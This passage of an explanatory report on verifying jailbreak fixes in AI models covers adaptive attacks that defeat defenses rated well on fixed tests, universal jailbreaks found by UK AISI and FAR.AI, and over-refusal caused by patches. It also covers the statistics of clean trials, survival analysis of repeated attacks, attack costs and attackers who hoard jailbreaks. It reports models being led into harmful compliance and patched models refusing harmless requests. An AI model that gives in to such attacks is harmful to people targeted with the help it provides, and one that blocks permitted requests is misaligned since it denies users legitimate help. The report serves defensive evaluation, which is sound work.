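Two of the defenses in the first row had let through as few as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks. One of the trained models had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent, which the adaptive attack raised to 96 percent. Developers could therefore learn almost nothing from the fixed tests about how well these defenses would withstand adaptive attacks.

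The study is a limited guide to real attacks. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Their automated attacks on filters also received the filter's confidence score, which a company can hide. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Later work tested stronger commercial systems. On a selected set of tasks, the people in the 2025 competition together succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. But in February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an automated attack that broke Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had largely withstood human testers. A test that uses only people or only software can miss attacks that the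 other would find.

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors. But *AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the tests left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, which can be especially effective against well-defended models but cost too much to run on that scale. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response* reports that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for one of those predecessors, GPT-5.5, within hours. OpenAI may have blocked it before FAR.AI's tests. AI Frontiers also describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

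### A test procedure

The steps below combine methods from these studies. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on jailbreaks.

1. **Replay the original attack.** Run it many times on both the old and the patched system. If it no longer works on the old system either, the test is broken or something else has changed.
2. **Try held-out variants.** Someone who did not work on the patch should write them and keep them secret from those who did. Variants that the developer uses to improve the patch become training material, and the next test needs new ones.
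3. **Keep the exploit and change the payload.** If the patched model refuses the original harmful question but answers others through the same exploit, the patch has only taught it to avoid one topic.
4. **Test sibling models.** Include the fallback model that receives blocked requests, older versions still in use, and products that share a component with the one that failed.
5. **Hire or build an adaptive attacker.** State the budget in attempts, hours and money, along with the attacker's skill and knowledge. The attacker should know how the patch works, because real attackers may find out.
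6. **Keep every successful attack as a permanent test.** Run the whole collection after each update to the model or the product around it.
7. **Check legitimate use.** Measure how often the patched system refuses harmless requests, especially ones that resemble the attack.

A permanent test can miss a regression if it covers only the route in the original report, as happened with Safari's 2013 test. *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends turning each jailbreak into a reusable template, so that later tests cover many versions of it. The exact wording of a widely shared prompt often stops working while the technique behind it still works in a new form. A developer can also remove the patch from a test copy now and then to confirm that the tests fail without it.

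Attacking one's own patches improves them. Iranmanesh and colleagues held out a set of human-written attacks that the agents never saw. Patches from a single attempt blocked an average of 78 percent of the held-out attacks that the official fixes also stopped. Patches from the full cycle of attack and repair blocked 85 percent, and the average cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09. For attacks that the official fixes had missed, the share blocked rose from 42 to 63 percent. A noticeable share of the human-written attacks still worked even after the automated attacker had no new attacks to try or had run out of time.

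### Harm to legitimate use

A patch that refuses everything would pass the first six tests. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) designed a check for patches that refuse harmless requests in less obvious ways. They collected 400 confirmed jailbreak failures, 50 from each of eight open-weight models. For each failure, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless requests. Five of the harmless requests copied the structure of the attack, and five reused its alarming words. For instance, a patch that blocks questions about making poison shouldn't make the model refuse to tell a parent which garden plants are poisonous.

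The researchers used these requests to test four repairs that adjust a model's internal calculations while it answers. On one Llama model, a repair raised refusals of the harmful prompts from 31 to 82 percent but lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 97 to 71 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points. On a Gemma model, the same repair lowered the share of harmless requests answered by 22 points and the MMLU score by half a point. A developer who tested only general ability would have missed nearly all of this damage.

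Another method largely avoided this damage, getting a small Qwen model to refuse 93 percent of the harmful prompts while still answering 94 percent of the harmless ones. Developers also need to test the model before patching it, because the unpatched models already refused between 18 and 40 percent of the harmful prompts. A developer who tested only the patched model would have credited those refusals to the patch.

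The percentages come from small models and one type of repair, so they don't apply to filters or retraining, but the same check would work for both. A company should check all its patches together as well as each one separately. If each of 50 patches blocks a different 0.1 percent of harmless requests, together they block about 5 percent.

PatchBench also provides some evidence that sibling models share failures. Of its 309 distinct prompts, 68 had caused a serious failure in at least two models. The true overlap is probably larger, because the researchers kept only the 50 most serious failures for each model. A prompt that caused serious failures in two models would be counted for only one if it missed the other's top 50.

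### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose a developer makes 300 independent attempts to break a patch and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1 percent, this would still happen about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The test therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once, as with the 500 emails to one executive.

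As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the success rate per try. To keep an attacker with 500 tries below a 5 percent chance of success, that rate must be no more than about 0.01 percent, and showing that takes roughly 29,000 clean trials. The developer needs about 58 clean trials for every try the attacker gets. Limiting the attacker's tries often takes fewer resources than running more tests. If the company reliably suspends an attacker after 20 tries, about 1,200 clean trials are enough.

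Trials are seldom independent in practice. Ten repeats of each of 30 prompts make 300 trials, but if the repeats nearly always give the same result, they provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. If the failure appears in none of those 30, its true rate could still be almost 10 percent.

The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones tested. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, out of more than 100 million possible ones, and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the same rule of thumb, up to 0.3 percent of all the combinations, or 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks. The true number may be zero, but 1,000 trials can't establish that, and they put no limit on attacks that use other techniques.

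Grading errors add to the uncertainty. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 24 percent of the jailbreaks that human reviewers recognized and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the failed attempts. People should therefore read the attempts graded as jailbreaks and a sample of those graded as failures.

### Counting the attempts a model withstands

Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same result for a model that is jailbroken on the third attempt and one that is jailbroken on the three-hundredth. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, preserves this difference. For jailbreaks, it uses the number of attempts instead of time. If testing stops before an attack succeeds, the analysis records that the model withstood at least that many attempts, which statisticians call a censored observation.

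The usual estimate of the share of attacks that a model still withstands after *n* attempts is

*S*(*n*) = (1 − *d*₁/*r*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*r*₂) × … × (1 − *dₙ*/*rₙ*)

where *rᵢ* is the number of attacks still under test at attempt *i*, and *dᵢ* is the number that succeed on that attempt.

For example, a developer tests 100 attack prompts, and 10 succeed within 10 attempts. The developer then drops 40 of the remaining 90 to save money and continues with the other 50, of which 10 more succeed by the fiftieth attempt. A simple count gives 20 successes out of 100, which is too low because it treats the 40 dropped prompts as if they would have kept failing. The model withstood 90 percent of the prompts in the first stage and 80 percent in the second, so the estimate for 50 attempts is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent withstood and 28 percent successful. This estimate is fair only if the developer dropped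 prompts without regard to how promising they looked.

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) applied the method to three small open-weight models. Each model received 60 harmful prompts, and each prompt was repeated word for word until the model complied or had withstood ten attempts. The Qwen model withstood 93 percent of the prompts, Llama 90 percent and Phi-3 Mini 48 percent.

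On Phi-3 Mini, 26 of the 60 prompts succeeded within five attempts, but only 5 of the remaining 34 succeeded in the next five. Topol describes the early attempts as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken. A simpler explanation, as in the two-group example of unequal behaviors, is that the easy prompts succeeded early and mostly hard ones remained. If so, closer monitoring of the first few attempts would do little about prompts that are easy every time.

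The study is preliminary, and repeated attempts magnify grading errors. In a separate check, Topol's automated grader disagreed with human labels in 17 percent of cases. Even a grader that wrongly marked 2 percent of refusals as jailbreaks would count about 18 percent of prompts as successful if the model refused each one ten times.

The most useful way to evaluate a patch is to compare the curves of attack success against number of attempts from before and after it. If half of the attacks used to succeed within 5 attempts and half now succeed only within 500, the patch has made attacking the model much harder, even though the attacks still work. A pass-or-fail test with a limit of 1,000 attempts would record no improvement.

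### Judging a patch by what it costs to break

Many failures have no known complete fix, so a developer who promises that they will never return will probably break that promise. A target of zero returns also gives companies a reason not to look for them. Developers can instead estimate how much time, money and skill the next successful attack would take, and whether that is more than the attack is worth to the attacker.

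*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AISI team had broken every model it tested. But one model took about 10 minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours. UK AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and the comparison is weak because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew but spent seven hours finding an attack that broke the second. Once someone publishes that attack, the next person may need only minutes to use it. A developer should therefore measure both the effort needed to find a new attack and the effort needed to reuse one.

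How long an attack takes also depends on what the attacker wants. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Davies attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. A developer therefore can't assume that an old failure will be gone from the next model just because that model is more capable.

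FAR.AI's newer estimates, in dollars, differ even more widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a figure of about $58 for Grok 4.5, compared with at least $14,000 for the two strongest models. A repair can also raise the cost of jailbreaking in one area and leave it low in others. Expert-guided tests found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other four areas.

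Even when every attempt in a test fails, a developer can estimate the minimum cost of a successful attack. If 3,000 independent attempts at 10 cents each all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.1 percent, so an attacker would need at least 1,000 attempts on average, or $100. The test itself costs $300, three times the estimated minimum. At that ratio, a company that wants to show that an attack costs at least $10,000 should expect to spend about $30,000, unless it can test more cheaply than an attacker can.

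How much an attack must cost to deter an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A cost of $58 may stop someone who wants one phishing email, but $14,000 wouldn't stop a well-funded group seeking a weapon. For prompt injection, it is even harder to judge what cost is high enough, because an attacker can spread the cost over many victims. An attack that costs $14,000 to find and reaches 100,000 users costs 14 cents per user.

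Cost estimates also go out of date as tools improve, so the developer should measure the cost again when a new attack method appears, even if the product hasn't changed.

### Why a quiet period proves little

A few months without new reports don't prove that a failure is fixed, though many companies will be tempted to treat them as proof. If a failure used to return at random about once every two months, three months would pass without a recurrence about 22 percent of the time even if the patch did nothing. Attackers may also have lost interest for unrelated reasons, or the company may be missing successful attacks.

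Some attackers may be waiting. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a jailbreak can be worth more later, when its owner can use it on a more capable model. But waiting is risky, because the developer may block the jailbreak in the meantime. The essay weighs the two with a simple model. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every *h* months. Using it today is worth one unit, and every *t* months of AI progress adds another unit. The expected value of waiting *d* months is then

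*V*(*d*) = 2^(−*d*/*h*) × (1 + *d*/*t*)

The first factor falls as the attacker waits, and the second rises. The two effects balance when ln 2/*h* = 1/(*t* + *d*), so the best delay is *h*/ln 2 − *t*, or zero if that is negative. The essay sets *t* to 4.3 months, which is how long the research group METR says it takes for the length of tasks that AI models can complete to double. If *h* is 6 months, the best delay is about 4.4 months. A company that closed the case after three quiet months would close it before this attacker planned to act.

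The incentive to wait is modest in this example. Waiting 4.4 months raises the expected value by about 22 percent, with a 40 percent chance that the jailbreak stops working first. An attacker who needs money now, or who dislikes risk, would use it immediately. So would anyone whose jailbreak had a half-life below about three months. Developers therefore make hoarding less attractive when they find and fix jailbreaks faster.

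The result also depends heavily on how the jailbreak's value grows. If it doubled every 4.3 months, instead of growing by one unit, an attacker with a six-month half-life would always gain by waiting longer. Nobody appears to have measured *h* for jailbreaks, and the essay gives no direct evidence that groups are holding them back, though it calls this reasonably likely. Most of the reuse in Tensor Trust came within a day, so many attackers don't wait, and a quiet period is better evidence about these casual attackers than about patient ones.

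Developers can check the logs to see whether people kept trying the same technique during the quiet period. Finding 10,000 failed attempts would be good evidence that the patch stops the people who are trying, but if there were no attempts, the patch hasn't been tested.

### When to close the case

No accepted standard defines when a developer may call a jailbreak fixed. "Fixed" can describe results of very different strength, so a company could instead record one of three more specific results.

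| Result | Evidence needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attack blocked | The original attack fails in repeated, conclusive trials | Almost any variant may work |
| Family contained | Held-out variants and new payloads succeed less often than a limit the company chose in advance; adaptive attackers fail or need much more effort than before; harmless requests still get answers | An attacker with more money, patience or skill may succeed |
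| Cause removed | The attack's path no longer exists, and testers who know the design can't find another way to use the weakness | A later update or a new feature may reopen the path |

A case with only the first result should stay open. The second result is enough to close a case if one more successful attack would do limited harm and the attack is no longer worth the effort. If a single success could be disastrous, the company should either remove the cause or keep the feature restricted. It should set the limits before testing, because a team that already has the results can easily choose limits that those results meet. Someone other than the patch's author should make the decision.

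When a team closes a case, it should also list events that would reopen it, such as a new model version, a new feature that can send data out, a public attack from the same family, or an easier way of finding attacks. Each should prompt a new round of tests, even if nobody has reported that the failure has come back.

By these criteria, the 99 percent figure for Anthropic's June 2026 Fable 5 filter establishes only the first result. FAR.AI's tests two weeks after the model returned add some support for the second, because they covered cyberattacks and found no universal jailbreak. The tests did not include adaptive attackers or measure how well the filter stopped variants of the Amazon technique, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the filter contains that family of attacks.
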